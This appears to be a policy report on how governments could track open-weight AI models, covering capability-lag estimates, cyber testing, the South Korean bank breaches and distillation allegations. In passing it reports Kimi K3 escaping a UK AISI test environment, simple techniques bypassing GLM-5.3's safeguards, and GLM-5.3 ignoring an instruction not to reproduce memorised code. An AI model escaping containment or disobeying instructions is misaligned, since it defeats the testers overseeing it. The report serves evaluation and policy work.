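The AI Office's strongest powers are least useful against open weights. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Europe could order a hosting site to stop offering a model, but it couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, also has much more to lose from ignoring the office than a start-up that only posts files.

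The office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The developers of many models already in use also have until August 2027 to comply, because they put those models on the European market before August 2025.

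Washington could not simply read the AI Office's files. The Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information and lets it share that information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that ensures they will protect it too. Even with an agreement, the files would contain little about users in Indonesia or Kenya.

### The network of AI institutes

Ten governments and institutions launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China wasn't one of them. The members later dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British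 government press release.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mostly works on how to test models. After its members met in Seoul in 2026, it published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated tests. Shared methods would let Japan's institute test one new model while Canada's tested another, and officials could compare the scores. Members could also test models in their own languages, which American testers often neglect.

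The same approach could work for adoption. If each member asked a random sample of its own companies the same ten questions every year, the network would have figures that no member could collect alone. The network has announced no such plan and can't make a member take part. Indonesia, India and Brazil, where a survey would be especially useful, were not founding members.

The two House chairmen who investigated Airbnb and DoorDash also want to work with allies. They discuss this in the last section of their recommendations, which starts on page 45 according to the House Homeland Security Committee's table of contents.

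### Export-control groups and treaties

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the export-control group whose subject is closest to AI. Its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technologies to control, and each country applies the lists through its own laws. Members also already share information about some of the sales they approve or refuse.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement make decisions by consensus, and Russia is one of them (NTI, *Wassenaar Arrangement*). Russian vetoes have blocked several additions to its control lists, which has led a growing number of states to adopt their own controls, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. In September 2025 the EU added items that Russia had blocked, including quantum technology and advanced chips, to its own list (WorldECR, *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements*, 2025).

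Wassenaar still partly functions. Its members updated the control lists in 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But they hold only one full meeting a year, and an open-weight model could catch up with the best closed one between meetings. More seriously, China isn't a member, and the lists exempt software in the public domain, much as American rules do.

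American and European officials have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" that would leave out Russia, according to WorldECR (2024). Such a group could combine its members' records of chip exports and find buyers who spread their orders across several countries. Like BIS, it would learn little about who has downloaded a model.

No existing treaty body is ready to do the job either. The International Atomic Energy Agency can count uranium because uranium is scarce and hard to copy, but model weights are neither. The UN created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 to summarize existing research, not to collect new data. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs a similar expert review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Commons committee is gathering evidence on how Britain could secure a global AI safety convention in 2027, but officials can't use a future convention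 to learn what happened this year.

### What independent groups supply

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, maintains a large public database of models and estimates how much computing power developers used to train them. It also runs tests and tracks large data centers through satellite images and public records. The congressional commission's staff used its data to count Chinese open models. A government monitor starting from nothing would need years to build a comparable record of older models.

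Much of Epoch's money has come from philanthropy, particularly Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch created, and had access to much of it. Some mathematicians who wrote problems learned of OpenAI's role only after the first results came out. A government that relied on Epoch would need to know who had paid for each project, though OpenAI's funding doesn't make Epoch's other data wrong.

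University and think-tank researchers can examine questions that developers overlook. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices the paper proposed, and most met none. RAND, which published the paper, gets most of its money from the US government, so it isn't fully independent.

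Private companies do some of the testing too. Irregular, a security company, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate and somewhat different test. Anthropic found a much smaller gap between GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, and its own Mythos, which did so in 14 percent. The Straits Times reports both results in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

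An official who saw only Irregular's result might think GLM-5.3 was far behind, while one who saw only Anthropic's might think it had nearly caught up. Several independent tests make such mistakes less likely. But neither company is neutral, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and Irregular has done testing for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Paying outsiders instead of building a monitor

Some people would conclude that the government should fund these groups and use their findings instead of building its own monitor. NTIA's 2024 proposal included funding for outside research, and UK AISI has a grant program worth more than £15 million. Meinhardt and colleagues urge policymakers to base their decisions on "a granular understanding of real-world deployment", and university teams could help provide that understanding.

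Monitoring by allied institutes and independent researchers might not cost much. If a survey interview cost $60, interviewing 1,000 companies in each of 20 countries would cost $1.2 million, about an eighth of CAISI's budget. A bank in Jakarta would probably be more candid with an Indonesian university than with an American embassy. The researchers could also publish results that embarrassed the Commerce Department, and their work could continue if CAISI lost another director.

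Outside groups are less suited to giving urgent warnings. A professor who finds a dangerous ability in a model may not know whom to call, and nobody in government has to respond. Grants also run out, but a yearly count is most useful if researchers repeat it the same way for a decade. The government would need to employ at least a few people to choose the questions, check the answers and pass on warnings.

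### Access that outsiders can lose

Getting access to data is the harder problem. A university team can't repeat Aubakirova and colleagues' study of OpenRouter traffic unless the company agrees, and it can't inspect the server records behind Hugging Face's download counts.

Independent testers depend on developers in much the same way. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How far behind are open models* complained that METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. Even government institutes face limits, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

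That dependence may grow. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and China's proposed export controls could cover "world-leading" language models, according to Ding and Anderson. Outsiders, like CAISI, would then have to test such models through paid accounts.

Testing also requires secure equipment. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of one of UK AISI's test environments, though it didn't try to break into other companies' websites. A university department with a few rented servers might not notice such an escape, so a government that paid for tests of hacking ability would also have to pay for containment.

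Governments could give outside researchers better access to data by law. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study certain risks. A similar American rule could require hosting sites and services like OpenRouter to give approved researchers totals by country and model, without customers' names. Researchers would keep their access even if a company closed its records to the public, but the rule wouldn't cover self-hosted models.

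## How much warning time a monitor would have

How fast a monitor has to work depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If open models usually match the best closed model about eight months later, a careful office that reports twice a year could still warn banks and power companies in time. If the lag is only a few weeks, a monitor would have to test models on or before the day of release to be useful.

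The two House chairmen who investigated Airbnb and DoorDash write in the House Homeland Security Committee's report that officials can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Published estimates of the lag range from about three to eight months, but a monitor can still get only a few days' warning about a particular model.

### Matching an open model to a closed one

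The usual way to measure the lag is to score a new open model, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same tests, and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen benchmarks. On that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier.

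This method measures how long ago closed models reached GLM-5.2's level, which was 3.4 months. But when GLM-5.2 came out with a score of 51, Anthropic's Fable 5 had already reached 60, and a bank preparing for attacks needs to know how soon an open model will reach Fable 5's level. The two periods are the same only if open models keep trailing closed ones by the same amount of time.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI averaged the gap between open-weight and closed models over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, instead of using a single model. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months.

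The "not significantly better" standard is generous to open models. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. When they instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the gap grew by half, to six months.

They also think their estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. In separate tests, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, according to The Straits Times. A model that does this can get the right answer on a public test without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

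The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, Epoch's four-month gap would be nearly eight months. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

### Why GLM-5.2 has several lags

CAISI (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only a little over four months behind on hacking.

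UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but on a long attack against a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because the model lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

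Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag vary just as much. CAISI put it about eight months behind overall, while UK AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking.

An easy test can hide the lag. On a set of high-school competition problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent and Mythos Preview, a much stronger closed model, scored 95 percent. On ExploitBench, which asks models to attack flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. An official who relied on the mathematics scores would conclude that there was no warning time left, which would be badly wrong for hacking. The measured lag also depends on skills that have little to do with security. Epoch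 AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind at judging photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Officials sometimes give broader ranges. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait of UK AISI said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems.

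| Source | Date | Method and scope | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Index of many benchmarks; average for January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Same index; average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro; public and private tests in several fields | About 8 months |
| Figueiredo | June 2026 | Remark by a UK AISI official | 5 to 7 months |
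| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2; Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro; cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2; all fields, matched to GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2; cyber only, matched to Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| The Straits Times, citing NIST | September 2026 | GLM-5.3; cyber only | About 4 months |

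It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. Epoch's average rose slightly, from 3 months to 4. UK AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months (for models released in the first nine months of 2025) to 4–7 months. Both could be right, because Epoch measures general ability and UK AISI measures only hacking. UK AISI's figures are more useful to a monitor concerned with cyberattacks, and they suggest that it has less time than a year ago.

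### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

When UK AISI published its estimate in July, it warned that the results didn't show whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Evidence that partly answered this question appeared within two months.

On 29 September, Anthropic researchers reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

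The comparison rests mainly on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 completed 50 attacks in 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview completed 56 in 410 (14 percent), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much by chance. On 100 tasks from Anthropic's own, harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 had solved none of them.

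The researchers also gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September. It found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Z.ai released the model in late August, about four months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April. CAISI and Anthropic therefore roughly agree on the timing, although Anthropic's headline compares GLM-5.3 with one of its own older models, while CAISI's estimate compares it with the leading systems.

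A model that matched Mythos Preview was probably still well behind the best closed models of September. In the joint test of Kimi K3 in July, the strongest American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, or nearly half. Mythos Preview did so in 14 percent of attempts in Anthropic's test. The setups may have differed too much for a direct comparison, but newer closed models had come out since April.

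GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 gained full control on none of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero in Anthropic's later tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A monitor that reported every six months could have correctly said in July that no open model it had tested could gain full control. By the end of August that statement would have been false, with the next report still four months away.

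### From lag to usable warning

Defenders can't use the whole lag, because the monitor needs part of it. The calculation is

usable warning = capability lag − (time to notice + time to test + time to tell defenders).

For hacking at the level of Opus 4.6, the lag lasted 131 days, from 5 February to 16 June 2026. CAISI took 22 days to finish testing GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish. A monitor that took a week to notice Opus 4.6 and then worked at the same speed would have published after 38 days, leaving defenders 93 days.

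At that speed, the monitor would give no warning if the lag were shorter than 38 days. With a lag of 30 days, for example, its report would come out eight days after the open model. An office that needs five or six weeks is still fast enough for every lag in the table.

A monitor can gain time by testing closed models before they are released. If it used the full 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 allows, the 93 days of warning would become 123. Developers also keep some models unreleased for longer than 30 days, so a monitor with their cooperation might learn about an ability well before the public could measure any lag.

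This kind of warning is vague. In March, the monitor could have told a utility that an open model as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 would probably arrive within the year. It could not have said that the model would be GLM-5.2, that it would come out in June or that its safeguards would let it write attacks on a browser. Utilities can fix known flaws without these details, but they may be slow to spend money on a threat with no name or date.

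### Kimi K3 in July 2026

A monitor has much less time to warn about a particular model. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it promised to publish the weights within 11 days, by 27 July. The joint British and American results came out on 23 July, so if Moonshot kept its promise, defenders had at most four days before anyone could download the model.

The exact release date is hard to establish. TechInformed reported that Moonshot had published the weights, and they were out by 4 August, so the warning time was between a few hours and 12 days. Either way, it was too short for most large organizations to fix much, but long enough to block some addresses and put extra staff on duty.

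The institutes' findings were fairly reassuring. On average, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 into the simulated network attack, but it was still well behind the leading American models. The same four days would have been much more worrying if the institutes had found a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3 is also the only model CAISI has tested recently for which it published results before the weights were released. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, but published the results in December, at least 25 days after the weights. For GLM-5.2, the delay was 31 days.

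GLM-5.3 was a missed chance to warn defenders early. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was three days more than Moonshot had given for Kimi K3. CAISI's assessment appeared about 20 days after the weights were due. If CAISI had been able to use GLM-5.3 through a paid account during those two weeks, it might have warned defenders about the most dangerous open model so far before criminals could run it.

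### The same eleven days for each candidate

The candidate bodies would have given very different amounts of warning about Kimi K3. The table below uses 27 July as the release date. Some figures are based on how fast each body has worked before. Others are assumptions: that a spy learned of the release two months before the announcement, that clearing the report for sharing took two weeks, and that a coordinating office needed a week to consult its members.

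| Candidate | How it would have learned about Kimi K3 | Warning before release |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts using public data | Download counts and derivative models | None |
| BIS | CAISI's results, then one day to act | 3 days |
| CAISI, with early access | Its own tests of the hosted model | 4 days |
| CAISI, waiting for the weights | Its own tests, at the pace of GLM-5.2 | 31 days late |
| Intelligence agencies | A source inside Moonshot | 58 days, without test scores |
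| Coordinating office | CAISI's results, then a week of consultation | 3 days late |
| UK AISI | Joint tests with CAISI | 4 days |
| Independent researchers | Tests of the weights, at Anthropic's pace with GLM-5.3 | About a month late |

BIS could have done little with its three days of warning, since it can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing. The intelligence agencies would have had by far the most time if they had had a source. A tip in May could have let CAISI prepare its servers and ask for an account before the announcement, which might have saved several of the seven days it needed in July.

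A coordinating office could use up all the warning time by adding one meeting. Deadlines set in law can also use it up. If ODNI had 30 days after release to assess a foreign model, as in one possible version of the lead-agency design, its report on Kimi K3 would have been due in late August. Even under the 72-hour deadline that CNAS recommends, the assessment would have been due three days after the first downloads. For these assessments to serve as warnings, the deadlines would have to run from the announcement.

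The EU's AI Office isn't in the table because Moonshot would have had to notify it only if Kimi K3's training crossed the AI Act's computing threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the threshold. If Kimi K3 took a similar amount, the office would have received no notification.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The House chairmen call the attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 an early warning. Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 customers, KB Kookmin Bank on 119 people and Hana Bank on 89. Yegaram Savings Bank, a smaller lender, reported a breach affecting about 40,000, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*.

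The evidence that the attacker used DeepSeek is fairly direct, but it comes from a private company. Researchers found folders the attacker had left open on the internet, which contained session histories and the settings for ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automates break-ins. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6. The analysis came from CrowdStrike, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying the South Korean agency Yonhap.

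The settings files matter because ARTEX alone would prove little about which model the attacker used. It can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). The South Korean government was more cautious than CrowdStrike. President Lee Jae Myung said on 6 October only that "signs have emerged" of AI use in some of the attacks, according to The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026). CrowdStrike's researchers have moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but nobody has identified the person.

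The case is a poor example of a short capability lag. V4.1 Flash scored zero in Anthropic's tests of complete attacks, so a monitor watching for the next Mythos Preview would probably have ranked it as a lesser threat. The South Korean authorities blamed weak authentication and said banks kept too much data and gave too many people access to it. A moderately capable model was apparently enough to exploit these weaknesses at several banks in a few days.

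The attacker also probably didn't download DeepSeek's weights. The researchers think ARTEX reached the model through a proxy or a reseller, so a company may have had records of the requests. If so, the breach is evidence about resold access to models, which publishing dates and lags don't measure.

The bank breaches show how slowly a warning can turn into action. Shinhan took more than 15 hours to notice its breach, Hana almost 42 and KB Kookmin nearly 68. If well-funded banks need up to three days to notice an intruder in their systems, four days' notice about a new model would leave them little time to act.

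### Evidence that would settle the pace

Current estimates of the lag use different models, tests and rules for deciding when two scores are equal. A better series would test each leading open model on the same unpublished tasks within days of its release and report separate lags for hacking, biology and general ability. Testers would also need to retest the older closed models, so that a change in the tests didn't look like a change in the lag. UK AISI could probably already do this for hacking. No comparable public series exists for biology, where a mistake might do more harm.

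A monitor should not publish only the average lag between closed models and their open equivalents, because the shortest lags matter most. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open developers needed more than a year to reproduce GPT-4's abilities, but DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. A monitor that planned around the average of these two lags would have been several months late for R1. It would take a dozen releases to estimate how often such short lags occur.

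The series should also record the number of days between a model's announcement and the release of its weights. Moonshot gave 11 days' notice for Kimi K3 and Z.ai planned to give 14 for GLM-5.3, but two cases from one summer don't establish a pattern, and either company could release its next model's weights without notice.

If the lags for hacking stayed above four months through the next dozen major releases, an office that needs five or six weeks could handle the general warnings, and early access would be useful but not necessary. If even two or three of those lags fell below 40 days, the government would need testers who could start before the weights came out.

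## Which facts require secret collection or legal compulsion

To start testing a model before its weights are released, a monitor needs nonpublic information. People who disagree about which agency should lead often disagree about how much of that information the job requires. If most of the necessary information is public, a civilian technical body such as CAISI can lead and ask other agencies for the rest. If the decisive facts are hidden, the lead agency needs spies, subpoenas or the power to make companies report.

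Facts are hidden for different reasons. Few people knew how heavily Airbnb used Qwen, mainly because nobody had asked in detail. US law can make an American company answer questions. A bank in Jakarta might answer its own regulator or a local university. A Chinese army unit that uses Qwen probably wants to keep that secret and won't answer anyone, so only an intelligence agency could find out.

### Self-hosted models

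An organization that self-hosts a model knows what it downloaded, though it may not know what is inside software it bought. Its cloud provider knows how many chips the organization rents but usually not which model runs on them, and the model's developer may know nothing about the deployment.

Large models are easier to detect than small ones because they need more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China (2026). At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chips have 141 gigabytes of memory each, so a user needs at least ten to load the model. Few organizations in Indonesia or Kenya own that much hardware, and a monitor could question the data center operators that do. A small Qwen model runs on a laptop, so a monitor would have no comparable hardware to look for.

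An analyst could also try to estimate how common self-hosting is from its cost, since the companies that would save the most are most likely to do it. But Uren points out that the House committees' November report compares only the prices of paid access, not the cost of self-hosting.

Legal pressure can get facts from companies inside the United States. The committees, which have the power to issue subpoenas, got Airbnb's figures by asking. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee said the inquiry was also examining how Chinese models reach companies "around the world", but all three companies it questioned were American. A House subpoena has no practical force against, for example, a bank in Jakarta.

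Indonesia's financial regulator could find out, for instance by adding a question about AI models to its regular bank inspections. If it shared only national totals with Washington, the banks would have little reason to object. Spies could learn about only one bank at a time, at great expense. Filling the biggest gap in the public data is therefore mostly a job for foreign regulators and survey researchers.

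### Military and government use

Armies and police forces often keep sensitive work on networks with no internet connection, so they have good reasons to run AI models on their own hardware. Their tenders and research papers sometimes name a model, but a tender shows only what a unit planned to buy. Intercepted messages or a source in the unit could reveal what it ended up using, and in China there may be no other way to find out.

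Most governments are less secretive about their chatbots. If a Brazilian ministry uses Qwen to sort tax queries, an embassy officer can probably find out by asking. Spying on friendly ministries to count their AI models isn't worth the harm it could do to relations. In 2013, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called off a state visit to Washington after reports that the NSA had monitored her communications.

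### Models still in the laboratory

American labs know what their unreleased models can do, and several share some of that information with CAISI by agreement. Legal compulsion would matter if one of them stopped sharing it. Chinese labs have no such agreement with Washington, so a monitor has to learn about their unreleased models from an intelligence source or from the labs' suppliers.

The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak, these firms include data-labeling companies, which employ people to write and grade training examples. If a Chinese lab ordered 50,000 graded examples of network intrusion, the labeling company would know something about the lab's next model before it could be learned from a download site at release.

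BIS could learn of such orders without spies by requiring the company to report them. But the lab could switch to a supplier outside the United States once it learned about the reporting, so this source might not last long.

### What American labs and officials alleged about distillation

Evidence of distillation is split between two countries. American labs have records of the requests their models received, but only the accused lab knows what it did with the answers.

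In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company linked more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*.

In a 10 June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* adds that, by Anthropic's account, Alibaba continued after the White House warned foreign companies about the practice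 in an April memo.

These totals average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. The case against Alibaba therefore depends on evidence that the accounts were connected, and only Anthropic has all of its own records.

On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said officials were finding watermarks of American models on many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the accusation against Moonshot in their September advisory.

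### The replies, and what would prove the claims

According to NDTV, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. China's commerce ministry said the American allegations had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures. In the state-run Global Times story *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by publication. They quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that the accusation was meant to hold China back.

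Outside experts also doubted the claim about Kimi K3. Researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for it, and some praised the model's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that others questioned whether Fable could have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because the two launches were so close together.

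Moonshot's reply doesn't settle the matter, because a lab can improve its architecture and also train on another model's answers. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. In its letter about Alibaba, it asked Congress to close loopholes in the chip rules and penalize Chinese labs that distill American models.

To confirm an accusation like the one against Moonshot, a monitor would have to establish four things:

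1. Many accounts were working together. Anthropic's own logs could show this.
2. Moonshot controlled the accounts. Payment and network records might show this, and investigators could get some of them from American companies with a subpoena.
3. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the answers. A source inside the company could confirm this, and tests of the published weights could provide supporting evidence.
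4. The training made Kimi K3 much better. To show this, someone would have to compare versions of the model trained with and without the copied answers, and Moonshot may never have made that comparison.

Bessent's watermarks would help with the third point. If officials published a secret prompt and the telltale answer, anyone could download Kimi K3 and check for it. But Chinese labs could then train the answer out of their next models, making the test useless on them. Officials may still have to produce some evidence if they punish a company. Alibaba sued in June over the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company, according to The Free Press Journal, and a company sanctioned for distillation might sue too.

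The first two points require the labs to compare records. Music Business Worldwide reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about distillation, but that Anthropic believes antitrust rules make this harder. The September advisory called for sharing that includes the government and "allied nations", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The draft Deterring American AI Model Theft Act encourages a government-supported center where labs could share what they find, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

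Such a center would need legal protection for the labs more than it would need the power to compel them, since they already want to share. It would have to carefully limit the data it collects, because customers' prompts can contain medical questions or company secrets. Account patterns would usually be enough. The center would learn about labs that reproduce American models, but not about the people who later download the copies.

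### The computing power behind a model

If a developer discloses how much data it used to train a published model, researchers can estimate the computing used from that amount and the model's size. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. About 6,400 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A cluster of that size would be easy to overlook among Southeast Asia's commercial data centers.

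An estimate of this kind doesn't show whose chips were used. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The server maker knows who bought the machines, and the data center's owner knows who rented them. BIS can demand the American company's sales records and, if Thailand cooperates, inspect the site. But smugglers will falsify the buyer's name in their paperwork, and then an informant or an intercepted message may be the only way to identify the buyer.

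### Legal tools and their limits

Five legal tools could make companies reveal more, but most would show little about how people use models in other countries.

| Tool | Who would report | Status | What it would show about use abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | American developers and owners of very large computing clusters | BIS proposed it in September 2024; the order behind it is gone | Almost nothing |
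| Customer identification | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Commerce proposed it in January 2024 and had not finished it a year later | Who rents American computing power, but rarely which model they run |
| Defense Production Act survey | American companies that BIS selects | Available as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act | Foreign sales of American products built on open models |
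| Incident reporting | AI labs, and possibly victims of attacks | The Super Intelligence Force is studying it for labs; the House committees want CISA to coordinate it | The model behind some attacks |
| AI bill of materials | Suppliers of software and AI products | The House committees recommended it in November 2026 | Models inside products that cross the American border |

BIS's 2024 proposal would have required quarterly reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including runs planned for the next six months. Developers would also have reported who possessed the weights, how the weights were protected and how the model performed in safety tests. BIS expected the rule to cover about a dozen companies, so it would have provided early warning about American models with little reporting burden. It would have revealed nothing about Chinese models, because Chinese labs were not subject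 to it and their largest known runs used only about a fifth of the threshold anyway.

BIS was still working on the rule when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. The agency could try again under the Defense Production Act, but critics argued in 2024 that Congress had passed the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software developers indefinitely.

The cloud rule would have made American providers verify foreign customers' identities and record their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Providers would also have reported foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Those reports might have included a Chinese lab that rented chips from Amazon in Virginia, but they would not have included a Thai company that owned its servers and rented them to Moonshot.

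The rule would also have affected huge numbers of harmless customers, such as a student in Nairobi who would have had to prove her identity to rent one chip for an afternoon. Some customers would have moved to Chinese or European providers, whose records an American monitor is less likely to get. Trump signed the executive order behind the identity checks in January 2021, so his administration could probably revive them more easily than the training reports.

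Surveys under the Defense Production Act are the quickest of these tools, because BIS already runs them and companies that refuse to answer can face penalties. In 2024, BIS surveyed American companies about Chinese-made chips in their products, and about half didn't know where their chips came from. A survey about AI models would probably run into the same problem.

Still, BIS could ask Anysphere how many people in each country use Composer 2, which public statistics don't show. The Act generally protects confidential business information, so companies could answer candidly, but BIS might be able to publish only totals.

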